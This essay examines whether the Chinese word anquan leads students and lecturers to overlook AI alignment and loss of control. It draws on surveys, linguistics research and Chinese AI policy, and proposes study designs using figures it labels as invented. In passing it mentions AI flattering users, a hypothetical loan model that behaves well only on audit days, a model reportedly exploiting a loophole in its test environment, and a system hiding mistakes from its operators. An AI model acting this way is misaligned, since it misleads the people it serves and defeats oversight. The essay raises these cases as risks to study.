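*China Youth Daily*, a national newspaper, has surveyed students several times, mostly about AI as a study aid. One survey, apparently from autumn 2023, covered 7,055 students, according to Sixth Tone's *Surge in Chinese Students Using AI for Academic Edge*. About 85 per cent used AI tools, and 79 per cent agreed that developing AI was crucial but needed proper oversight. About 60 per cent worried about misuse, such as unfair competition, false information and copyright infringement.

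In July 2025, *Chinese Students Combat AI-Generated Errors in Academic Work* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that 97 per cent of students in another of the newspaper's surveys had encountered false information from AI, including invented references. A year later, *超九成受访大学生将AI作为"全能学伴"* (*China Youth Daily*, 2026) reported on a survey with 1,032 valid responses, coincidentally the same number as Zeng and Sun's. In it, 57 per cent of students said that wrong or outdated answers had misled them in their studies. The lower figure does not show that AI had become more reliable, because students can encounter a false answer without believing it.

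In the 2026 sample, 48 per cent said relying on AI had weakened their ability to think, solve problems or write, and 40.5 per cent said it had made them lazy. The published list of problems does not include AI pursuing the wrong goal. The article comes closest to discussing alignment when Meng Tianguang, a professor at Tsinghua, advises students to beware of AI's tendency to please its users. Flattering users instead of informing them is a good example of misalignment, but Meng presents his warning as study advice.

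*China Youth Daily* also asked students whether they knew what counted as reasonable use of AI. About 14 per cent were unclear, and 53 per cent chose "basically clear, but occasionally blurred". VietTimes' *Hơn 99% sinh viên Trung Quốc sử dụng AI* (2026) describes another Chinese survey, of 1,953 students at more than 400 universities, in which over 60 per cent were unclear where reasonable use ended and abuse began. Much of the difference may come from the answer options, since *China Youth Daily* offered that middle choice. In the larger survey, fewer than 30 per cent said that their university offered systematic courses on using AI.

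Academic researchers tend to define risk in similarly practical terms. *The impact of risk perception on perceived benefits of generative artificial intelligence* divides students' perceived risks into information quality, security and privacy, ethics, technical limitations and law. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* defines "AI threat" as worry about problems such as declining competence, loss of privacy, academic misconduct and an uncertain future. A student who feared that people would lose control of AI might score low on both measures.

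*Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* adds another meaning of "controllable". It found that Chinese humanities and social science students with greater "perceived controllability" felt less threatened by AI. The term seems to refer to students' confidence that they can manage AI in their own lives. A student may feel in control because she can close the chatbot window, but that doesn't help if the danger is an AI system that its operators cannot stop.

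Recent polls still show much more optimism about AI in China than in the United States. An essay in the magazine Asterisk cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents but fewer than 45 per cent of Americans thought AI was more beneficial than harmful. *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026) begins its explanation of the contrast with job prospects. Neither comparison covers what people think AI anquan means.

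### What these surveys leave open

Corvino and Li did not ask students what anquan means, and none of the surveys described here shows whether a course changed students' minds. A student who ranked misaligned AI last might have studied alignment for a term and found the arguments unconvincing, or might never have heard of alignment. The second case would support the claim that anquan hides the subject, while the first would count against it.

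Students at Tsinghua and Peking are also unusual. Corvino and Li chose them partly because many will become influential and because both universities have prominent AI programmes. *A mixed-method study on undergraduate students' perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025) covered a very different group, 167 students at a private Chinese university, and included open-ended answers. But it was about AI tools in education, and the sample was small.

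Some students may also have held back their real views. Corvino and Li promised anonymity but collected WeChat IDs to pay the students, and they acknowledge that people in authoritarian countries may give the answers that seem safest. They count two questions as political, on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, and most students agreed with the government on both. Students ranked surveillance first among AI risks, which suggests that their caution had limits. But that option also included loss of privacy, so a student worried about an app selling her address could have chosen it too.

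### Three wordings and one course

A better study would randomly assign students to three groups and ask each student to list up to five examples in their own words. The first group would list problems of 人工智能安全. The second would see the same Chinese sentence with the English term "AI safety" in place of 人工智能安全. The third would list "ways in which AI could cause harm" (人工智能可能造成的危害), without either term. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the wording. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, randomised wording in a survey of American adults, and its *Appendix B* gives the questionnaire.

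Free listing is feasible with Chinese respondents. Tsinghua CISS's *Risks and Governance of AI from the Perspective of Chinese Youth* (2020) describes a questionnaire that asked people to comment on the future of AI in one sentence. In the new study, two people who did not know which wording a student had seen would sort the answers into four categories: state security and prohibited content; attacks and misuse; everyday problems such as cheating or unemployment; and systems that pursue unintended goals or escape control. The everyday category is necessary because AI can put people out of work without malice or misalignment.

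Students may recognise a concern that they did not think to list, so after making their lists, all three groups would read a short account of the loan model that behaves well only on audit days and say whether it was a case of 人工智能安全. If few students in the first group had listed anything similar but most now said yes, most would count the concern as 人工智能安全 but few would think of it when they saw the term. The questionnaire in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) similarly combined 12 named risks with ten scenarios.

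The account should not contain the word 失控 (loss of control). CISS found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI, so students might not agree on what it means.

Everyone would answer the same questions, worded the same way, again after a course. The researchers would also need a comparison group of students who had not yet taken the course, because a widely reported AI accident during the term could change everyone's answers. Suppose the share listing misalignment or loss of control rose from 8 to 38 per cent among students who took the course, and from 8 to 14 per cent among those who had not. The best estimate of the course's effect would be 30 − 6 = 24 percentage points.

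Surveys of students could include a simple question about whether people can always just turn an AI system off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 15 per cent of AI experts familiar with "scalable oversight" agreed that they can, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. The survey cannot show whether learning the concept changed experts' minds or whether worried experts were more likely to learn it. Asking students before and after a course would help to separate these explanations.

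The study would not need to be enormous. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

students. For 10 and 20 per cent, that is 196. For 10 and 15 per cent, it is about 680. Corvino and Li's sample, split three ways, could have detected the larger difference but probably not the smaller one. Comparing whole classes would take more students, because classmates hear the same lectures and tend to give similar answers.

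### Which results would support which claim

The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of students in each group who list at least one example of misalignment or loss of control, assuming that students still waiting for the course do not change.

| What the result would suggest | 人工智能安全: before → after | "AI safety": before → after | Plain description: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
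| The word obscures the concern | 8 → 9 | 22 → 23 | 24 → 25 |
| The course narrows the word | 20 → 7 | 21 → 20 | 22 → 21 |
| The course teaches the concern as anquan | 8 → 38 | 11 → 33 | 10 → 35 |
| The course teaches it under another heading | 8 → 10 | 10 → 18 | 9 → 31 |
| Students have not met the concern | 4 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 6 |

The first two rows would support the claim that other meanings of anquan hide the concern, but only if students who saw the Chinese term listed spies, banned content or hackers instead. In the first row, students arrive with a narrow idea of the word, while in the second they pick up that idea on the course. The third row would support the claim that the word leads teachers to cover alignment. In the fourth, students learn about the problem but don't think of it as anquan, as might happen with Shanghai Jiao Tong University's textbook.

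In the last row, 4 per cent of students listed the concern when the Chinese term was used, and hardly more did with the plain description. A researcher who had tested only the term might have mistakenly blamed the word for the low figure.

The English group's results also need careful interpretation. Many Chinese students will translate "safety" back into 安全, and others will know "AI safety" from American companies and websites. A high figure for this group could mean that English-language sources discuss loss of control more, even if the English word is no clearer.

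The researchers should run the study separately for general AI, cybersecurity and national security courses, at ordinary universities as well as famous ones, and keep the slides to check what each lecturer taught. They should pay students without linking the payments to their answers. They could also ask how many classmates would list each kind of danger, since people may report other people's views more freely than their own. Rethink Priorities tried this in its American poll. About 9 per cent of adults thought extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, but respondents guessed on average that 18 per cent did. Some may have been hiding their own fears, though others may have guessed badly.

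## Does the word hide the problem?

None of the surveys of Chinese students tested whether the word anquan makes them overlook alignment, so the claim that it does rests on an argument. The argument has four steps:

1. Students learn what AI safety is from the ways in which people use anquan.
2. Those uses mostly concern the state, prohibited content and attackers.
3. A word's common senses crowd out its rare ones.
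4. Students therefore overlook alignment and loss of control.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about crowding out. Without that claim, it shows only that lecturers leave something out, which they could do in any language.

### Learning a word from its uses

People learn most words from examples rather than definitions, and Chinese students get few definitions of AI anquan. The Ministry of Education did not define it in its April 2026 plan. If a student hears the phrase in a national security class, then in a news report about deepfakes and then in a lecture on hackers, she can reasonably conclude that these are the topics it covers.

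But a technical term differs from a word that a child picks up at home, because a lecturer can define it on one slide. Students can also learn about a danger without learning its official name. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of three prominent scientists, mostly from Chinese-language sources, including speeches to Chinese audiences. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, for example, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that "we have already lost control" of machines that are still rudimentary, although people had expected this to happen only when robots rivalled human intelligence. He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, not about a system escaping its operators, but a student who heard him would have had good reason to ask about both.

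So how anquan is used probably shapes what students think the word means. Its effect on their ideas about what can go wrong with AI depends on how much else they hear.

### Which uses are common?

According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until about the end of 2022. Lecturers who entered the field before then would have learned the term in that sense. Students meet the other two common uses in the compulsory national security course and in the engineering lectures on attacks.

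Outside AI, however, anquan mostly concerns accidents. Chinese speakers use it for seat belts, fire exits (安全出口), food and building sites, and parents say 注意安全 ("take care") to children leaving the house. Hardly any of these uses involve an enemy. If people think of a word's common senses before its rare ones, a student hearing "AI anquan" for the first time should think of a machine that hurts someone by accident, which is quite close to misalignment.

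Even if only uses of the whole phrase 人工智能安全 matter, as a defender of the argument could fairly reply, the mix of those uses is changing. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan of 24 current and future AI anquan standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that it includes plans for standards on loss of control and alignment. In May 2026 three government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued a policy on AI agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehaviour. The policy also covers data poisoning, so attacks and loss of control appear together. A count of the phrase's uses would probably have supported the argument in 2022 and might still do so today, but less strongly.

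### Cups, blues and bottles

Linguists call the use of one word for two meanings colexification. In Spanish, for example, *taza* can mean a cup or a mug. Linguistic relativity is the idea that such differences between languages affect how people think.

Boutonnet, Dering and colleagues tested it with cups and mugs in *Seeing Objects through the Language Glass* (2013). They measured brain activity while native speakers of Spanish and English viewed a series of pictures in which one of the two objects was common and the other rare. Although nobody had asked the participants to compare cups with mugs, the early brain response to the rare object was stronger in the English speakers, who have a word for each object, than in the Spanish speakers, who have one word for both.

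Colour produces a similar effect. Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*). In *Russian Blues Reveal Effects of Language on Color Discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues used 20 shades of blue to test 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers. Each participant saw one square above two others and had to choose the lower square that matched it. Russian speakers were roughly a tenth of a second faster when the two lower squares fell on opposite sides of the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy*, an advantage English speakers didn't show. It disappeared when the Russian speakers silently rehearsed a string of digits during the task, which suggests that they were using the colour words while comparing the squares.

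These experiments support the idea that a difference can be harder to notice when a language doesn't have separate words for it. But the effects are small, and nobody concluded that Spanish speakers are unable to distinguish cups from mugs.

A study that included Chinese speakers, however, suggests that people can use one word for many things and still see how those things differ. For *Knowing versus Naming* (1999), Malt, Sloman and colleagues showed 60 ordinary containers to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Chinese. One Chinese word covered 40 of the 60, while English speakers divided most of them between "bottle", "jar" and "container". But the three groups agreed much more closely when they sorted the objects by similarity than when they named them.

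Anyone who blames anquan for hiding a concept risks repeating an earlier mistake in this research. In 1981 Alfred Bloom, an American psychologist, argued that Chinese speakers were less inclined to reason about what would have happened if the facts had been different, because Chinese has no special verb form for this. Two years later Terry Kit-fong Au gave Chinese–English bilinguals a new story in more natural Chinese, and nearly all of them understood it. Bloom had mistaken a problem with his materials for a gap in Chinese speakers' thinking.

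### Feathers and rowers

Research on ambiguous words is more useful for a technical term than the studies of cups and colours, which concern things people can see. Rodd, Cai and colleagues studied how people choose between a word's meanings in *The impact of recent and long-term experience on access to word meanings* (2016). In one experiment, about 1,800 people heard ambiguous words in a radio programme that made one meaning clear. When they later encountered the words without context, they were more likely than usual to think of that meaning. The effect faded quickly, though some of it lasted up to 40 minutes.

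The researchers also tested 213 amateur rowers on words such as "feather", which in rowing means turning the blade of an oar flat. Rowers thought of the rowing meaning more often if they had rowed that day, even though they had typically rowed eight hours before the test. Those with more years of experience also thought of it more often.

These findings are the best support for crowding out. A cybersecurity student who has spent three years studying attacks would be expected to think of attacks on hearing 人工智能安全, much as a rower thinks of oars on hearing "feather". But they also undermine the idea that a rare sense stays hidden. The rowing sense of "feather" is very rare in English, yet people learn it easily once they start rowing. A few good classes on misaligned systems might likewise teach students the rarer sense of anquan.

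The comparison is also imperfect because "feather" has separate meanings that compete, so someone thinking of an oar is not thinking of a bird. Anquan has a more general meaning, roughly freedom from danger, which includes danger from both hackers and misaligned systems. In this respect it is more like "bird". People asked to name birds will mention sparrows long before penguins, but they will agree at once that a penguin is a bird.

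Crowding out is also hard to distinguish from simple lack of exposure. Suppose 6 per cent of the examples of AI anquan that a student has met involve a system that misbehaves without an attacker. Asked to list five examples, she picks each at random from what she has met. The chance that she lists at least one of the rare kind is

1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27

So 73 per cent of students like her would list none, even though no sense of anquan had displaced another. Their lists would accurately reflect what people had told them. To blame the word, a researcher would have to show that students list misalignment less often than their exposure predicts, or that they list it more often when the question omits anquan.

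Finally, the lack of separate words may result from how people think about AI rather than cause it. In *Conceptual Similarity and Communicative Need Shape Colexification* (2021), Karjus, Blythe and colleagues had people play communication games in an artificial language. Players tended to use one word for similar meanings, but avoided this when they often needed to tell those meanings apart. Chinese nuclear engineers, who needed the distinction, have separate words for safety and security. People who work on AI may not have them yet because until recently few needed to say which they meant.

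### From the word to the student

Even if this account of the word is right, students may still notice the problem. Chinese has 对齐 for alignment and 失控 for loss of control, and neither term contains anquan. Chinese speakers can also distinguish dangers without either term. Zhang, for example, separates 滥用, deliberate misuse, from 误用, which he uses for accidents. A student who knows these words can describe a misaligned system without calling it an anquan problem.

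Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities did rank misaligned AI last among causes of human extinction, but American adults also put AI last.

The argument is strongest for a student who takes one general course, hears about AI risk only in the week on anquan and never looks further. But the gap in her knowledge comes from what the lecturer teaches that week, so a different title would help her only if it led the lecturer to teach something else.

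### Departments, money and permission

An explanation based on institutions doesn't need a theory about words. Lecturers teach what their departments know, what brings money and jobs, and what is unlikely to get them into trouble.

China made cybersecurity a top-level graduate discipline in 2015, so the field has schools, degrees and staff, whereas alignment has a few research groups. Someone hired to teach network defence will teach attacks on AI because that is what he knows. Ji Xiaoyu's laboratory at Zhejiang University calls the subject "AI security" in English, so the ambiguity of *anquan* in the Chinese title of his lecture hardly explains why it covers attacks. National security courses often have teachers from schools of Marxism or police universities, who have little reason to have read about reward hacking.

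There is less evidence on funding. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, has called for investment in dealing with AI's risks to match the enthusiasm for developing it. But Logogram observes that the academy has not been a major producer of safety research. Weng Chunlu's paper on AI breaking through human control received money from a national research grant for national security. This suggests that funding is available to researchers who can present loss of control as a state security problem, though one grant is not enough to tell how common such funding is.

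Regulation gives clearer incentives. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment. When the regulator's teams audited compliance, they focused strongly on how often models gave appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. A graduate who can prepare a chatbot for such an audit is immediately useful to an employer. Being able to tell whether a model behaves differently when it isn't being monitored may be a more important skill, but companies don't need it to get a chatbot approved.

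It is harder to know what lecturers consider politically safe. Logogram argues that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, but can speak quite freely when the leadership has not settled on a view. They seem to be allowed to discuss loss of control. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. Ordinary lecturers have less protection than Yao, but they could quote his warning.

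Two related subjects are riskier. One is whether China should slow down. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, apparently without harm to his career. But when American AI leaders urged restraint in September 2026, the state newspaper *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The other is whose values an AI system should share. A lecturer can easily explain how preference training works, but may hesitate when a student asks who chose the preferences.

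Some people may also see the problem as a foreign one. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were discussing, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could experience them. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) quotes his remark, but also reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, exploited a loophole in the closed environment where an American company was testing it. Lecturers who agreed with Xu would see little reason to spend a week on the problem, whatever Chinese word they used for it.

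The institutional explanation is weak because it can account for almost anything. Whether a course includes alignment or leaves it out, the choice can be attributed to whether the department had an expert. The explanation also assumes that words and institutions are separate. Suppose a dean needs someone to teach a new course called 人工智能安全 and gives it to the university's School of Cyberspace Security (网络空间安全学院), whose staff teach attacks. The word would then have influenced the course before any student heard it. This seems more plausible than a direct effect on students' minds, though it is a guess about how deans assign courses.

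### A language with two words

Japanese offers a rough test because its speakers can use 安全性 (*anzensei*) for safety and セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*), borrowed from English, for security. When Japan set up an AI Safety Institute in 2024, the government even transliterated "safety" as セーフティ. The separation isn't perfect, since the Japanese term for national security, 安全保障, begins with the same two characters as 安全性. Still, a lecturer can easily make clear that a class is about safety rather than hacking. If the shared word were the main obstacle in China, one might expect more teaching of AI safety in Japan.

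Japanese university courses do not seem to offer much structured practice in technical safety, such as attacking a model to find its faults, examining how it works inside or checking it for bias. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) compares descriptions of university courses in Japan with those of courses elsewhere, mostly American, and rates this practice "limited" or "limited/varies" in all three of its Japanese entries. One of these, at the University of Tokyo, teaches AI and social justice through lectures, workshops and a short paper. *Beyond Prompting* concludes that Japanese universities emphasise ethics and basic literacy, and that relatively few courses combine instruction in what AI can do with systematic safety evaluation.

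This is weak evidence against the idea that a second word is enough. Three entries are a small sample, and Tan and colleagues call their survey illustrative. Practical testing is also different from alignment, because a course could explain misaligned goals well without asking students to test anything. Tan and colleagues rated a Princeton AI safety seminar "limited" even though it includes alignment, so the rating does not measure how much alignment a course teaches. Japan and China also differ in many ways besides vocabulary.

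In the Chinese lectures on attacks, security takes up time that might have gone to alignment. In Japan, ethics and social questions seem to have taken the place of safety evaluation. A shared word can't explain the Japanese case, which looks more like a result of who was available to teach.

Tan and colleagues also show that a willing lecturer can start teaching AI safety quickly, without waiting for a new Japanese word. At a science and engineering university in Japan, they taught a seven-week course that covered misspecified rewards, alignment and corrigibility (an AI system's tendency to accept human correction). Thirty-five students enrolled in 2024. Of the 19 who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved the aims for ethics and safety, though those who did not answer may have been less pleased.

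Their paper also includes a chart in which 58 per cent of "Japanese students" chose unemployment as AI's main moral problem, while "AI mistakes" and "malicious AI" got 3 per cent each. But in the original survey, by Ghotbi and Ho (2021), 315 of the 467 students were not Japanese. All 467 attended an international university in Japan and chose from a list. The chart is therefore very weak evidence about the Japanese language, including whether having two words makes students worry about safety.

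### An approved word

The opposite argument is that the word anquan helps. Chinese leaders have approved it, so a researcher who studies loss of control as a problem of AI anquan is working on a national priority. The word is also broad enough that an official worried about deepfakes and a professor worried about extinction can support the same statement about it. A lecturer can cite that statement if a colleague objects that the subject he teaches sounds like science fiction.

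The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best example. Leading universities, laboratories and think tanks launched it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the association gives a small but powerful group of experts a platform that legitimises their genuine concern about the risks of the most advanced AI.

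The Association's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It puts development first, while the English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be meant to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development the main focus at home. That is plausible, but the order may also be a habit, since official Chinese texts that mention both usually put 发展 (development) before 安全.

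The Association's launch text is more informative than its name. Under the heading of AI anquan, the Chinese version calls for early warning about AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" (灾难性或生存性风险) to humanity, so the founders used their strongest language with Chinese readers too. But neither version uses "loss of control" or 失控, and "alignment" in the English version refers to coordinating countries' AI strategies.

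The Association could do little by itself. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. At the World AI Conference that July, Chinese companies renewed their earlier safety pledge under the Association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing this time. The Association's well-attended panels at the conference were a small example of absorption outside a classroom, since many in the audience were probably hearing about the risks of AI agents and similar topics for the first time.

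China kept a lower profile at February's AI summit in India than it had in Paris, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, but the Association was still active in 2026. On 18 July it held an evening meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, which more than 70 people attended, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao named three main risks: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", presumably the decline of people's own thinking. The same account describes the Association's aim as AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". The official formula and discussion of loss of control fit together naturally at this meeting, but it was closed, and its participants were experts, company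 representatives and officials, not undergraduates.

Writers close to the security agencies have used the word in the same way. After TC260 published its first Framework in 2024, a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body ran four commentaries on it. In one, a researcher from that body highlighted the provisions on keeping human control and aligning values. In another, experts from a national laboratory quoted Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, according to Concordia AI. A cybersecurity lecturer who read the journal for work would have seen loss of control discussed there.

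Chinese researchers began this work before it had official approval, which is a problem for this argument. Huang wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and he co-wrote the 2021 paper about artificial general intelligence with Gao Wen and others. Chinese scientists also published comprehensive surveys of alignment research before the party leadership called for oversight of AI anquan in 2024. Official approval may have followed the research rather than made it possible.

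Still, permission may matter more in teaching than in research, because a lecturer has to justify a week of a compulsory course to a committee, while a researcher writes for a few specialists who already take the subject seriously. But nobody has cited a lecturer who says that the word anquan got such a week approved. Even with permission, a lecturer could spend the week on security topics such as firewalls.

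### The price of approval

One risk of official approval is that officials, who already have a use for "control", may replace the question of whether people can control AI with the question of whether the state controls it.

At Davos in January 2025, the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes of a car, saying that nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control. The comparison helps show the difference between the two questions. Alignment researchers want to know whether the brakes work, while a government may be more interested in who controls them, though that makes no difference if the brakes have failed.

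Concordia AI describes a long analysis of AI and national security, published in December 2024 by the head of the office at a research centre with close ties to the security authorities. It covers adversarial attacks, unexplainable models, deepfakes, cyberattacks, disruption of society and the danger of China falling behind. It repeats that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", but does not explicitly discuss loss of control. A student could learn from it that AI must be controllable without learning that a system might resist control.

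In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. The danger he described may be real, but it comes from abroad. The *Global Times* similarly attacked Anthropic by arguing that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development". It used a term for machines escaping human control to argue about how countries should treat each other.

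However, Chinese officials do not always recast the problem this way. The May 2026 policy on agents calls for users to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say, and it makes developers responsible for intervening when something goes wrong. Neither is control by the state. In early September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, asked for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems, which is a concern about what the models themselves might do. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI expects to be the world's first.

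State control can also help with human control. Somebody needs the legal power to order a company to shut down a dangerous system, because the company may not want to lose money for every hour the system is off. But legal power is not enough, since a ministry with full authority over the student loan model would still see no reason to intervene.

### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts predict different results when one thing changes and the rest stays the same. If the word anquan itself narrows students' ideas, a lecturer who gives identical classes under the titles 人工智能安全 and 人工智能风险 ("AI risk") should get different answers from students afterwards. If departments are responsible for the narrowing, the title should matter little, but moving a course from a cybersecurity school to an AI school should change what students learn.

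Researchers could begin by comparing syllabuses. The invented figures below show the percentage of courses that explain alignment or loss of control.

| School | "Anquan" in the title | "Risk" in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 10 | 15 |
| AI | 45 | 50 |

The title makes a difference of five percentage points within each school, while the schools differ from each other by 35 points. Such a result would support the institutional explanation.

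But suppose deans give 80 per cent of the courses with "anquan" in the title to cybersecurity schools, and only 20 per cent of those with "risk". Then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 45 = 17 per cent of anquan courses explain the concern, compared with 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 50 = 43 per cent of risk courses. The gap is now 26 points, although the title still makes a difference of only five points within any school. Someone who compared titles and ignored departments would conclude that the word narrows what lecturers teach, but most of the gap would come from deans assigning courses to schools by title. The remedy would be to change how deans assign courses rather than to change the word.

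Taiwan would be a useful comparison because people there also use 安全 for both safety and security, under a very different political system. If courses there cover alignment much more often than similar courses on the mainland, the shared word can't be the main obstacle. If they leave it out just as often, the word becomes a more likely explanation, though a shortage of specialists could have the same effect.

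The mandatory standard for agents will offer another test if it covers loss of control. The institutional explanation predicts that once companies need people who can meet the standard, cybersecurity schools will start to teach loss of control within a few years, still under the name anquan. If the word is a serious obstacle, lecturers are likely to be slower to add the subject, or students are likely to keep associating anquan with hackers even after the lectures have changed.

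Version 2.0 of the Framework made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025. In version 3.0, a year later, TC260 warned of a self-accelerating trend in AI that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times. If lecturers were waiting for permission to teach the subject, they should have added it to their courses after these dates, and their slides should cite the documents. Courses that already covered it would be evidence against this explanation.

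To test whether gaining approval has narrowed the idea of control, a lecturer could set an exam question about a system that hides its mistakes from its operators and ask what should happen next. A student who had learned about control by the state might answer that the authorities should order the company to switch the system off, while one who had learned about human control would first ask how anyone could detect the hidden mistakes.
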